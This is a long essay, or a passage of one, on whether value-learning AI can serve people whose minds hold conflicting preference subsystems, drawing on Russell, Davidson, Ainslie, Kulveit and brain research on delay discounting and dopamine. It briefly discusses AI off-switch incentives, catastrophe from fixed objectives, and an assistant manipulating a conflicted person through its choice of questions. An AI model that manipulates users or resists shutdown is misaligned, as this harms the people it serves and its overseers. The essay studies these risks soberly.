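# Conflicting Subsystems in the Human Mind and the Limits of Machine Value Learning

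## What it would mean for a machine to satisfy a person's preferences

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of its theory starts by assuming that a person has preferences, that a machine can find out what they are, and that a good machine satisfies them as far as circumstances allow. In this approach, called value learning, the machine infers what a person wants from behaviour, speech and other evidence, and then acts on the result. The approach becomes harder to apply if a mind consists of subsystems that each rank outcomes in their own way and each have some influence on what the person does. A machine might then try to infer a single set of preferences for somebody who has several.

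A woman who watches short videos in bed might tell her phone's assistant at nine in the evening that she wants to be asleep by eleven. At ten to eleven she keeps tapping on new videos, and when the assistant dims the screen, she turns the brightness back up. The assistant could lock the app, following what she said at nine, or keep playing videos, following what she is doing now. It could also ask her, but her answer will probably differ from the one she would have given at nine. Any of these choices may serve one thing she wants at the expense of another.

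### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. At nine in the evening, Ruth ranks being asleep by eleven above being awake at one. An outcome can also be an entire future. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose work underlies much of value learning, describes human objectives in *If We Succeed* (2022) as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles whose possible results are entire futures. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the control of AI, Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films of their own future life and picking one. In his view, a school-leaver's choice between "librarian" and "coal miner" is weaker evidence of what they prefer, because the job titles leave out nearly everything about the lives they would lead.

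A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and preferred gambles get higher expected numbers. Not every set of preferences allows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 what it takes, and textbooks usually give their result in terms of four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes or gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I cannot compare them" is not a possible answer.
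- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to that person, as B for certain.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, as long as the two gambles are otherwise the same.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, some utility function represents them, and the person chooses as if maximising its expected value. The third condition also provides a way to find the function's numbers. If "asleep by eleven" gets 1 and "awake at one" gets 0, we can ask Ruth which gamble between those two would be just as good to her as falling asleep at midnight for certain. If she names a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of being asleep by eleven, midnight gets 0.7. Any other zero point and any other positive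 unit would represent her preferences equally well. The numbers alone therefore don't determine how to compare one utility function with another, which matters if a single mind can contain more than one.

A person's preferences are coherent if a single utility function can represent them. For such a person, "optimal satisfaction" can be defined exactly as the machine taking the available action with the highest expected utility for that person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences can be represented this way if they meet certain conditions, but whether anyone's preferences meet them is a question for psychology.

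Ruth's ranking at nine may well meet all four, and so may her ranking at ten to eleven. But the two rankings are opposites, so no single function over those outcomes represents both. Suppose instead that she feels both pulls at the same moment and ranks neither outcome above the other, without finding them equally good. Then her preferences violate completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) equates having a single utility function with having complete preferences, and then drops the assumption. It instead describes a person who has several utility functions in mind and weighs them against one another. The weights can shift between decisions, so the person may choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. The paper also notes that statistics and machine learning, including work on large language models, tend to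 overlook incomparability when gathering data on preferences. If a form offers only two options, a respondent who cannot rank them will still tick one.

### From behaviour to a utility function

In the simplest form of value learning, a machine observes what a person does, infers a utility function that would explain the behaviour, and acts to maximise that function's expected value.

The best-known method for the middle step is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each step the machine takes, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method runs from behaviour back to rewards. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay of 2017, explains how rewards and utility fit together. Let R be the reward for moving from one state of the world to the next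 by a given action. The utility of a state is then the expected sum of all rewards from that state onwards, often with later rewards counting for less:

U(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

For someone in a garden, smelling a rose has a positive reward and pricking a finger has a negative one, but the utility of being in the garden also depends on what comes next, such as a wedding or a prison sentence. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee has a positive reward for that owner in those circumstances.

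Russell finds two flaws in using this method alone. The first is that a robot that copied the reward function it had learned would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's objective. The second is that the robot only watches. A human who wants good help would do better to explain where the spare coffee is, and the robot would do better to ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but the standard method doesn't allow for teaching or questions.

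Russell's remedy rests on three principles, which he worded in terms of "values" in 2017 and "preferences" in 2019. As he restates them in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He changed the word because readers had taken "values" to mean moral convictions, whereas he meant the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He explains this in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, written for the magazine Noema.

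The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. Its two players, a human and a robot, both receive the human's reward as their payoff. The human knows the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which it updates as the two interact. The uncertainty matters because the robot can reduce it. Russell points out that a machine that could learn nothing further should behave exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. A machine that can get more evidence can do better by asking or waiting. The same reasoning can give the robot a motive to leave its off-switch alone, though Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this motive also depends on the human being good at choosing in line with their own preferences.

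Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* give a small numerical example. A human values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ dollars. Her θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. The robot starts by treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples or fifty of each. If only her own move counted, she should make two staples, which are worth $1.02 to her, against $1.00 for one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she clearly prefers them and make ninety more, for a total of $46.92. If she gives up two cents to inform the robot by making one of each, it infers that she is close to indifferent and makes fifty of each, for a total of $51.00.

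### One human, one function

Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game both assume a single utility function, but in different places. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being observed has a reward function and behaves in accordance with it. The assistance game includes the assumption in its rules, under which the human "knows" the reward function. Russell uses "knows" in a restricted sense. A human may act on a reward function without being able to state it, just as an English speaker knows the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the rule. The assistance game therefore does not require people to be able to describe what they want, but it still requires that they act on a single function.

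The human in the paperclip example has a single θ. Suppose she instead had two subsystems, one with a θ of 0.9 and the other with a θ of 0.1, and made one of each item as a compromise between them. The robot would see the same move and again conclude that she hardly cares which she gets. It would then make fifty of each, which would be worth 50 to each subsystem, whereas making only a subsystem's favourite would have been worth 81 to that subsystem. This may be acceptable as a compromise, but the robot would have reached it through a false belief about her.

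Russell's three principles commit him to less, since they mention neither rewards nor functions. But a machine can realise preferences "as fully as possible" only if some ranking determines which outcomes realise them more fully. His other remarks suggest he has in mind one ranking per person. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he spoke of a human's "overall preference structure", of which a request for coffee is a small local sign. In the passage Gardels quotes, Russell proposes a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth. The conflicts he discusses in his reply to Gardels are between different people's preferences, and he accepts that somebody will have to make trade-offs between them.

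Researchers have since extended the assistance game to humans who are imperfectly rational, to humans who do not know their own preferences, and to several humans at once. The first two extensions do not by themselves give a person more than one utility function. The third has several, so one could try to treat Ruth as a small group of people, if her subsystems are enough like people for that to make sense.

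### What Russell concedes

Russell accepts that real people do not fit the basic model. In the 2017 essay he calls humans "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited" and concludes that robots will probably need much better cognitive models of people before they can learn from such behaviour. His usual illustration is chess. A machine that assumed players were perfectly rational would infer from the loser's moves that the loser wanted to lose. If it accounted for the limits of human calculation, it would infer that the loser wanted to win.

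But chess is an easy case, because the loser has one clear preference and carries it out badly. Weakness of will may be different. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell describes people who know what they ought to do and do something else, and people whose "emotional subsystems" drive them to acts they later regret. He treats both like the chess player's mistakes, as deviations from rationality that make the underlying preference harder for a machine to infer. To infer preferences despite these deviations, he proposes assuming "minimal rationality", which means that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine could then infer that somebody who takes a thousand-dollar bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

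This is a sensible reply to the sceptic who suspects that a chess champion secretly wanted to lose every game, but it helps less with Ruth. She needed no calculation to ask for an early night or to tap on the next video, so minimal rationality lets us infer a preference from each choice, and the two inferences contradict each other.

In 2022 Russell also conceded that researchers still have to work out which version of a person a machine should try to help: the person as they are in 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average over the years. *Human Compatible* discusses this problem at more length. Patients' wishes about end-of-life care often change dramatically once they become seriously ill, and it is unclear whether doctors should respect the earlier or the later wishes. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and wanted them to ignore whatever he begged for once he heard the Sirens.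 Yet in the same chapter Russell writes that his principles require machines to implement the current preferences of current humans. He is writing there about moral change over generations, such as changing attitudes to animals. If the same rule applied within a single evening, the sailors would have to untie Ulysses and the assistant would have to play Ruth another video.

### Two claims

Two claims about people like Ruth should be tested separately. The first is that a machine cannot satisfy such a person optimally, because the person's subsystems conflict and no outcome is best for the person as a whole. The second is that the machine can still avoid catastrophe.

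Either claim could be true without the other. Ruth's subsystems might disagree about bedtime and still leave one best compromise, and then the claim about optimality would fail for her. The claim about catastrophe needs its own support, because an error about what people want can be harmless in a weak machine and ruinous in a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about catastrophe, and establishes conditions under which it provably does. Under those same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, so a machine that acted at random would cause no catastrophe even though it would satisfy nobody optimally. But a value-learning machine that settled on one utility function for Ruth, stopped learning and grew very capable would be pursuing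 the kind of fixed objective the paper warns about.

Two passages in *Human Compatible* come close to the two claims. Under the heading "Do Humans Really Have Preferences?", Russell answers that of course they do, in the sense that there are futures people would like and futures, such as near-term extinction, that they would prefer to avoid. He finds it "much murkier" how people would like their lives to play out in detail. Among other complications, he discusses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that each person has an experiencing self and a remembering self with conflicting preferences, but he does not conclude that the conflict leaves no best outcome. In the other passage, which Gardels reproduces, Russell writes that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way without any catastrophic effect on humanity, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This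 passage separates error from catastrophe much as the two claims do, but it concerns disagreement over moral questions with good arguments on both sides, while Ruth's disagreement is over when to go to sleep.

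## What a mental subsystem with its own preferences is

Ruth wants to sleep and also wants to keep watching. Most mixed feelings of this kind need no special theory. Somebody buying a sofa can want both comfort and a low price without having a divided mind. Calling Ruth's two desires "subsystems" makes a stronger claim, which needs some explanation.

### Three conditions

For value learning, a subsystem is a part of a mind that has its own ranking of outcomes and influences what the person does through that ranking. The ranking must also be more than an input that a single evaluator weighs against other inputs before the person acts.

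A subsystem's ranking can contain as few as two outcomes. In the *Republic*, Plato describes thirst as a desire simply for drink, of any amount or quality. Thirst of this kind ranks drinking above not drinking and leaves everything else unranked. A blink reflex has no ranking, because the eyelid closes when something comes near the eye, whatever the result. One way to test for a ranking is to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the person tries another. If Ruth's phone battery dies and she reaches for her tablet, something in her ranks watching above not watching, and her tapping is more than a habit.

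The condition about influence excludes a wish that last summer had been drier, because the wish moves nobody to act. It also excludes the coffee Ruth drank after dinner, which keeps her awake but doesn't rank outcomes. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson similarly holds that a person's desire and belief give the reason for an action only if they show what was desirable about it and also caused it. We can test whether a subsystem's ranking causes an action by changing what the action leads to. If Ruth put the phone down once the app ran out of new videos, the prospect of new videos was probably what moved her.

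It is harder to show that a ranking is more than an input. "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (Davidson, 1982) gives a useful example. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge. He gets off, walks back and returns the branch to the path. Suppose he had judged that, everything considered, going back was not worth the time and trouble. His desire to remove the danger had already counted in that judgment and was outweighed. The same desire then made him ignore his own principle of doing what he judges best. Davidson locates the irrationality in this second effect.

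The example suggests a test. A subsystem's ranking can keep affecting behaviour after the verdict has gone against it, whereas a consideration weighed by a single evaluator affects behaviour only through the verdict. The test is hard to apply because observers cannot see verdicts, only what people do and say. A man who says the trip isn't worth it may have given the branch more weight than he admits. So behaviour alone will rarely settle whether somebody has a subsystem or just an unusually strong desire.

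### Conflicts that need only one ranking

A trade-off is one of several ordinary things that look like conflict between subsystems but are not. A tenant who takes a dark flat because it is cheap may miss the light for years, but she would have taken the bright flat if its rent had been low enough. She has a single ranking in which light and money both count. Davidson similarly argues that a person can judge what is best, everything considered, only if the competing considerations already belong to the same division of the mind.

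A mistake about means is also different from a subsystem with its own preferences. A man who wants to sleep might take a caffeine tablet from the wrong packet, but he stops as soon as somebody tells him. Ruth has no such mistake to correct, because she already knows how another video will affect her morning. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its scientific background to the economist Richard Thaler's Nobel prize, separates cognitive limitations from self-control problems, which prevent people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work them out.

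People also make random errors, such as pressing the button for the wrong floor in a lift, and these go in all directions. A machine that treated Ruth's late nights as random errors would predict that she accidentally falls asleep too early about as often as she stays up too late, and its predictions would be wrong in the same direction every night.

Changes of preference over time are harder to separate from conflict. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but meat at dinner time. He shops at three, knowing he will change his mind. He can't use these rankings to decide what to buy unless he regards one of them as right. The case is different for a diner who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. He knows he does this, and he would get the amount right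 if he telephoned his order at three. Shefrin and Thaler take two terms for the difference from Donald McIntosh, who wrote on the psychology of rational action. "Discontinuity of purpose" means that preferences change over time, and "incoherence of purpose" means that more than one system of preferences influences a person at the same moment. Ruth's case is discontinuity if she has stopped caring about sleep at ten to eleven, but it looks like incoherence if she still thinks she should sleep and taps anyway.

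Finally, preferences that depend on context can look like the preferences of separate subsystems. Somebody who orders iced water in July and hot tea in January has a single ranking if we describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "tea on a cold day". But with enough detail ("a seventh video at ten to eleven on a Tuesday"), any behaviour fits a single ranking. The added detail explains the behaviour only if we have some reason to think it matters to the person, other than that it makes the theory fit.

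### Models of a divided mind

Plato wanted to show that the soul has the same kinds of parts as a city, so that justice in both means each part doing its own work. He starts from the principle that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object at the same time. An archer who pushes and pulls a bow at once, for example, does so with different hands. Some people are thirsty but refuse to drink, so Plato concludes that one part of the soul urges them to drink and another forbids it. He calls these parts appetite and reason.

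Plato then tells the story of Leontius, who was walking up to Athens when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look but was also disgusted. He resisted for a while and covered his head. Then he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, called his eyes wretches, and told them to take their fill of the fine sight. Plato concludes that anger can fight desire, so the soul has a third part, spirit. He separates spirit from reason by noting that children are full of anger from birth, long before they can reason.

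Plato's principle seems to produce too many parts. A traveller who gets home hungry and tired wants both to eat and to sleep, and by the same reasoning hunger and tiredness would each need a part of the soul. The story of Leontius is better evidence than the principle, because he decides against his desire and then acts on it while still rejecting it. He has an attitude towards his own desire, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt later made such attitudes central to his account of persons.

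Davidson was puzzled instead by how to explain an irrational action without making its irrationality disappear. Giving the agent's reasons makes an action look reasonable from the agent's point of view, so the man's return to the park no longer seems irrational if we explain it entirely this way. Saying that a blind force moved him doesn't help, because blind forces are neither rational nor irrational. We need a thought or desire that causes another without being a reason for it. Davidson finds clear cases of this between two people. Suppose I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to enter my garden, and you come in to look at it. My desire caused yours but was not a reason for it, and you may not even have known of it. He proposes that something similar can happen within one mind if it has parts that are each more consistent than the whole. The parts can share beliefs and desires, and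 he pictures them as "overlapping territories".

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tries to explain how intelligence could arise from parts that have none. He describes a child playing with blocks. One agent, Builder, adds to the tower, another, Wrecker, tries to knock it down, and both belong to a larger agent called Play. Play competes with agents for eating and sleeping, and a long struggle between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play against them. Conflict at one level can therefore decide the outcome at the level above. However, many of Minsky's agents are so simple that it is hard to say they rank anything.

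Shefrin and Thaler began with behaviour that economists could not explain. In standard theory, consumers cannot make themselves better off by restricting their own choices. Yet Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest, even though an ordinary savings account seemed better in every way. In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler describes a similar puzzle at home, where his dinner guests were happy when he took away the bowl of cashews they had been eating.

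Their model treats a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. The doer in period t controls that period's spending, c_t, and gets a satisfaction Z_t(c_t) that always rises with spending. The planner ranks whole plans by a function of all the doers' satisfactions:

V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), where total spending cannot exceed total income.

Someone with $300 to last three weeks might have a planner that most prefers to spend $100 a week, and a first-week doer that most prefers to spend all $300 at once. A Christmas club puts some of the money out of that doer's reach.

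The planner's function takes the doers' satisfactions and weighs them, which by itself would make the doers fail the condition about inputs. But each doer also controls spending in its own period directly, so its ranking can have an effect twice, first through the planner's plan and again when the money is at hand, much like the desire of Davidson's man in the park. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences.

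George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, wanted to explain why preferences reverse as a temptation comes near and how people sometimes resist without anybody taking the cashews away. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he argues that people, like the pigeons in earlier experiments, value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay:

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Let k be 1 per hour. Suppose a video at eleven is worth 3 to Ruth and feeling rested at seven in the morning is worth 15. At nine in the evening, the video is two hours away and has a value of 3/3 = 1. The rested morning is ten hours away and has a value of 15/11, or about 1.36, so she plans to sleep. At ten to eleven the values are about 2.57 for the video and 1.64 for the morning, and she watches. Under the exponential discounting of standard economics, the passing hours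 would multiply both values by the same factor and the order would never change.

Ainslie describes the result as bargaining between successive selves. Ruth tonight would like to watch now and have all the later Ruths go to bed on time, but if she watches, she has less reason to expect that they will. If she comes to see tonight's choice as a precedent that decides the whole week, then at ten to eleven she compares seven videos with seven rested mornings. With the numbers above, the mornings win narrowly, by 2.89 to 2.87.

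Ainslie's selves are borderline subsystems. They exist at different times, and a single discount curve generates all of them, so one could describe them as one system whose preferences change. But they resemble subsystems in that each self's choice depends on a forecast of what the others will do.

### Two models made with value learning in view

In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, posted *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* on the forum LessWrong. Unlike the earlier models, it addressed what a machine should learn. Dai offered it as a test case for anyone proposing an algorithm that extracts a person's preferences.

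Dai imagines an agent with two parts. The master, which stands for the unconscious mind, ranks outcomes by health, sex, status and power. It cannot act directly but controls the slave, which stands for the conscious mind, by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its goals. The slave chooses every action, does all the talking, and normally knows nothing about the master. A mathematician with such a mind might sincerely say that she loves number theory for its own sake, then one day find that mathematics bores her and that she cares about politics, because the master has switched her goals to gain more status. The model also accounts for politicians who sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once they have it.

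A machine that watched the mathematician for a month would learn that she values number theory, and everything she said would confirm it. If it watched for thirty years, it might notice that her interests tend to change when her prospects for status do, and it might infer the master's ranking. It would then have to decide whose preferences to serve. Dai considered three answers. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's values look like the real ones and the slave's like the subgoals of a subroutine. If we count only the slave, perhaps because only the conscious part matters morally, the result depends on when the machine extracts the slave's values. The third answer is a compromise between the two, but Dai was not sure what would justify one.

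Dai's toy model deliberately leaves out weakness of will, so it doesn't describe Ruth, who knows she is in conflict. But it does show that a complete and honest record of what somebody says and does in one period can omit the ranking that will determine their behavior in the next.

Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Active inference adds that the brain can also reduce the error by acting to make the world match the prediction. Kulveit suggests that many motives work this way. A subprogram tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable level for it, and signals an error when the actual level differs. The person then feels a need to act. He thinks utility functions may describe these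 subprograms better than they describe whole people, whose decisions result from many subprograms interacting.

He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If we treated the results of repeated games as the choices of one agent, those choices would not generally maximise any sensible utility function. Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose one subsystem can either allow half an hour of videos or lock the phone in a drawer, and another can either stop after half an hour or hold out for as many videos as possible. The compromise is half an hour of videos and an early night. But each subsystem does better by its own ranking if it refuses to compromise, whatever the other does. So Ruth locks the phone away at nine, searches for the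 key at eleven and gets to sleep at one, having watched very little. A machine that treated her as one agent with one utility function would conclude that she likes such evenings best, even though both of her subsystems rank the compromise higher.

Kulveit expects people to look more coherent when their subsystems manage to bargain, or when a single subsystem is in charge, as in experiments on narrow topics. A machine that learned from such experiments could overestimate how coherent people are in other situations. For example, someone who trades shares at consistent prices may trade off money, free time and friendship at very different rates on different occasions.

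Asking the person does not solve the problem, because the choice of question can favour one subsystem. At ten to eleven, an assistant could ask Ruth either whether to play the next video or whether she will be glad tomorrow that she watched it, and it could predict her answer to each. Kulveit argues that if her subsystems disagree, her answers could be quite arbitrary, and the machine would have a lot of power to manipulate her. Conflict can also leave a person unable to act, neither approving nor disapproving, which a machine might mistake for indifference. Kulveit proposes research on "inverse game theory", in which a machine would observe several interacting players and infer the objectives of each, rather than infer a single objective as in inverse reinforcement learning.

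Kulveit calls his account of the mind a best guess and says he has no formal training in neuroscience. His argument about value learning depends little on predictive processing, because any theory in which decisions result from unresolved interaction between several preference rankings would lead to the same problems.

### Little people, or one description among many

An old objection to dividing the mind is that the parts turn out to be little people. If a smaller person inside Ruth makes her watch videos, we have to explain the smaller person, and if that person is also irrational, we may need a still smaller one. In *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), Edmund Henden finds the objection plausible against theories like David Pears's, in which the parts plan and manipulate each other like rational individuals.

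Henden also rejects more modest theories. Sebastian Gardner holds that the mind contains lasting clusters of beliefs and desires, each built around a goal such as pleasure or achievement, and that a desire for another drink draws strength from the pleasure cluster. Henden replies that if clusters are a general feature of minds, all behaviour comes from some cluster, including sensible behaviour. So the existence of clusters doesn't explain why the desire for a drink overrode the desire to follow one's judgment. He also argues against Davidson that the flower example shows only that a desire can produce an effect indirectly. My desire affects you through the flower, and a desire to drink can affect my action by making me ignore my principles, without any division of the mind.

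Henden prefers other explanations of weakness of will. Wine's calming effect may catch somebody's attention and strengthen the desire to drink it, a reward may become more tempting because it is near, or a smoker may accept a cigarette to relieve the tension of wanting it. He thinks that saying a part of her mind controls such a person adds nothing to saying that her motivation no longer matches her evaluation. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, however, Miguel Amen defends Davidson against John Heil's similar objection that other models can explain irrationality without dividing the mind.

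Charlie Steiner raises a different doubt in "Models Modeling Models", part of his series *Reducing Goodhart*. He points out that any physical system has many possible descriptions, and that we can describe a thermostat in several ways without concluding that it contains several agents. Similarly, we can model a person's preferences with many partial models that mostly agree in everyday life but give different answers in unfamiliar cases. A few behave like agents, for instance when people hide temptations from themselves or reward themselves for doing chores, but most do not. In the runaway trolley problem, Steiner feels drawn both to saving lives and to not killing, but he isn't tempted to make an internal deal to push the lever one way for a while and then the other. He imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models, whereas talk of subagents usually suggests a couple of dozen distinct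 ones.

Steiner's view removes the little people, but it does not give a value-learning machine a single utility function to find, because Steiner thinks that no model is the true one. If one were true and the machine didn't know which, it could update on evidence and average over the remaining models, as Russell's robot does with its possible reward functions. On his view, the machine has to choose how to combine the models, and he suggests that people's preferences about how they want to be modelled and how they want their conflicts settled should guide that choice.

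The problem for value learning arises whenever a person has conflicting rankings that each influence behaviour. Supporters of subsystems therefore do not need to claim that the parts plan, are conscious or know about each other. Davidson says that his divisions do not require a "little agent". Even on Henden's account, Ruth's evaluation ranks sleep first and her motivation ranks videos first, so the assistant still faces the same dilemma.

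This reply does not show that a machine should help with both rankings. If Henden is right, one could treat the strength of Ruth's late-night motivation as a fault, much as Russell treats weakness of will, and have the machine serve only her evaluation. The reply also makes subsystems easy to posit. Economists have proved that a model with enough selves can explain any set of choices, so fitting two subsystems to Ruth's evening is weak evidence that she has them.

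## Evidence that human minds contain conflicting subsystems

Choices alone are weak evidence for subsystems, so researchers have also looked for other kinds of evidence. Some scanned people's brains while they chose between rewards, and others removed a chemical messenger from the brains of rats. Psychologists compared how much an experience hurt with how people remembered it, and neuroscientists tested patients after surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. Most of this work found some kind of division. The important question for value learning is whether each part ranks outcomes and acts on its ranking, or only supplies information to a single ranking.

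### Money now and money later

Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. Economists often describe this with a two-parameter formula. A sum u is worth u if it arrives immediately and βδᵗu if it arrives after a delay t. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is at most 1, is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Then $11 tomorrow is worth $7.70, which is less than $10 today. If both sums are about a year away, β applies to both, so the $11 is worth $7.70 and the $10 is worth $7.00.

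The formula can fit behaviour whether or not β and δ correspond to separate systems in the brain. Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen thought they did, and published a test in *Science* in 2004. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, while each person chose repeatedly between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from zero to six weeks, with the two payments always at least two weeks apart. Afterwards, the experimenters paid each person according to one of their choices, picked at random.

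Several brain regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money today. Their activity changed little depending on whether the earliest payment was two weeks or a month away. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were about equally active at every delay, and more active when the choice was difficult. These lateral regions were more active than the regions that responded to immediacy when people turned down money today to get more later, but the two groups were about equally active when people took the money. McClure and his colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one compete for control.

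The scans showed only that the regions sensitive to immediacy respond when an early payment is available. The team assumed that these regions almost always favour the earlier payment. But the regions might instead register how much the options are worth to the person, since most people value money today more than the same money later. The team tried to rule this out by removing the effect of value from the data, assuming that people discount later payments at a constant 7.5 per cent a week. A constant rate leaves out the extra value that people put on immediacy, so the correction may have been too small for choices that included an immediate payment.

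Kable and Glimcher tested this alternative in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They first used ten people's choices to estimate each person's k, the parameter in Ainslie's formula that sets how steeply someone discounts delayed rewards. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day, $40 in thirty days is worth about $31 now, but for someone with a k of 0.1 it is worth only $10. In the scanner, one option was always the same sum paid immediately, while the other varied in amount and delay. Since the immediate option never changed, it could not explain why brain activity differed from one trial to the next.

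Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed money, as inferred from their choices. McClure's team had assigned all three regions to the impatient system, but a purely impatient system should have valued the delayed money much less than those choices implied. The result supports the one-valuation-system hypothesis, which holds that the brain combines everything relevant to a choice into a single value for each option and then compares the values.

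The two sets of measurements are compatible. McClure's team compared choices that included money today with choices that did not, and a region that registers overall value would be more active when money was available today. Kable and Glimcher offered immediate money in every choice, so they could easily have missed an extra response to immediacy on top of the value signal.

Later studies have found support for both sides. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the 2004 result to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water with delays of minutes. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, participants looked at rewards without choosing between them. Activity in their medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala did not differ between a reward due in 10 days and one due in 100. This looks more like a special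 response to immediacy than a value signal that declines smoothly with delay, although the paper acknowledges that participants may have ignored the difference because they had nothing to decide.

Choices about food also provide evidence for a single value signal. People weigh healthiness against taste, and *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* cites brain scans in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex appears to combine the two. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, a 2024 study, summarises a model with five brain systems, which handle sensory information, memory, value, comparison and movement. Only one of them computes subjective value, so a brain that fit this model would have several systems but only one ranking of its options. An earlier review, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, found no agreement on what each region contributes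 to such choices.

On balance, the work on delay supports separate inputs more than separate rankings. If the one-valuation-system hypothesis is right, Ruth's ranking changes as the next video gets closer, which is McIntosh's discontinuity of purpose. The experiments don't show whether she also has two rankings at once, because nobody asked the people in the scanner which option they thought they *ought* to take. A desire that persists after the person has judged against acting on it, like that of Davidson's man in the park, would have looked the same as any other preference.

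### Wanting without liking

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces give some indication of whether they like a taste. The experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of the rats' brains. These rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But when somebody put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. They could even learn to dislike the taste, gaping at it after aversion training.

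Stimulating the dopamine system had the opposite effect: rats worked harder for food but showed no sign of enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine adds a motivational pull to rewards and to the cues that predict them. They call this pull incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire.

An animal can be drawn to something that only hurts it. Normally a rat touches an electrified rod once or twice and then stays away. When experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat came near the rod, the rat kept returning despite repeated shocks and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When they paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the opposite effect.

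Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people report wanting a reward but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. When they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45 per cent may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients crave far more of their medication than prescribed, but don't like it more than other patients do.

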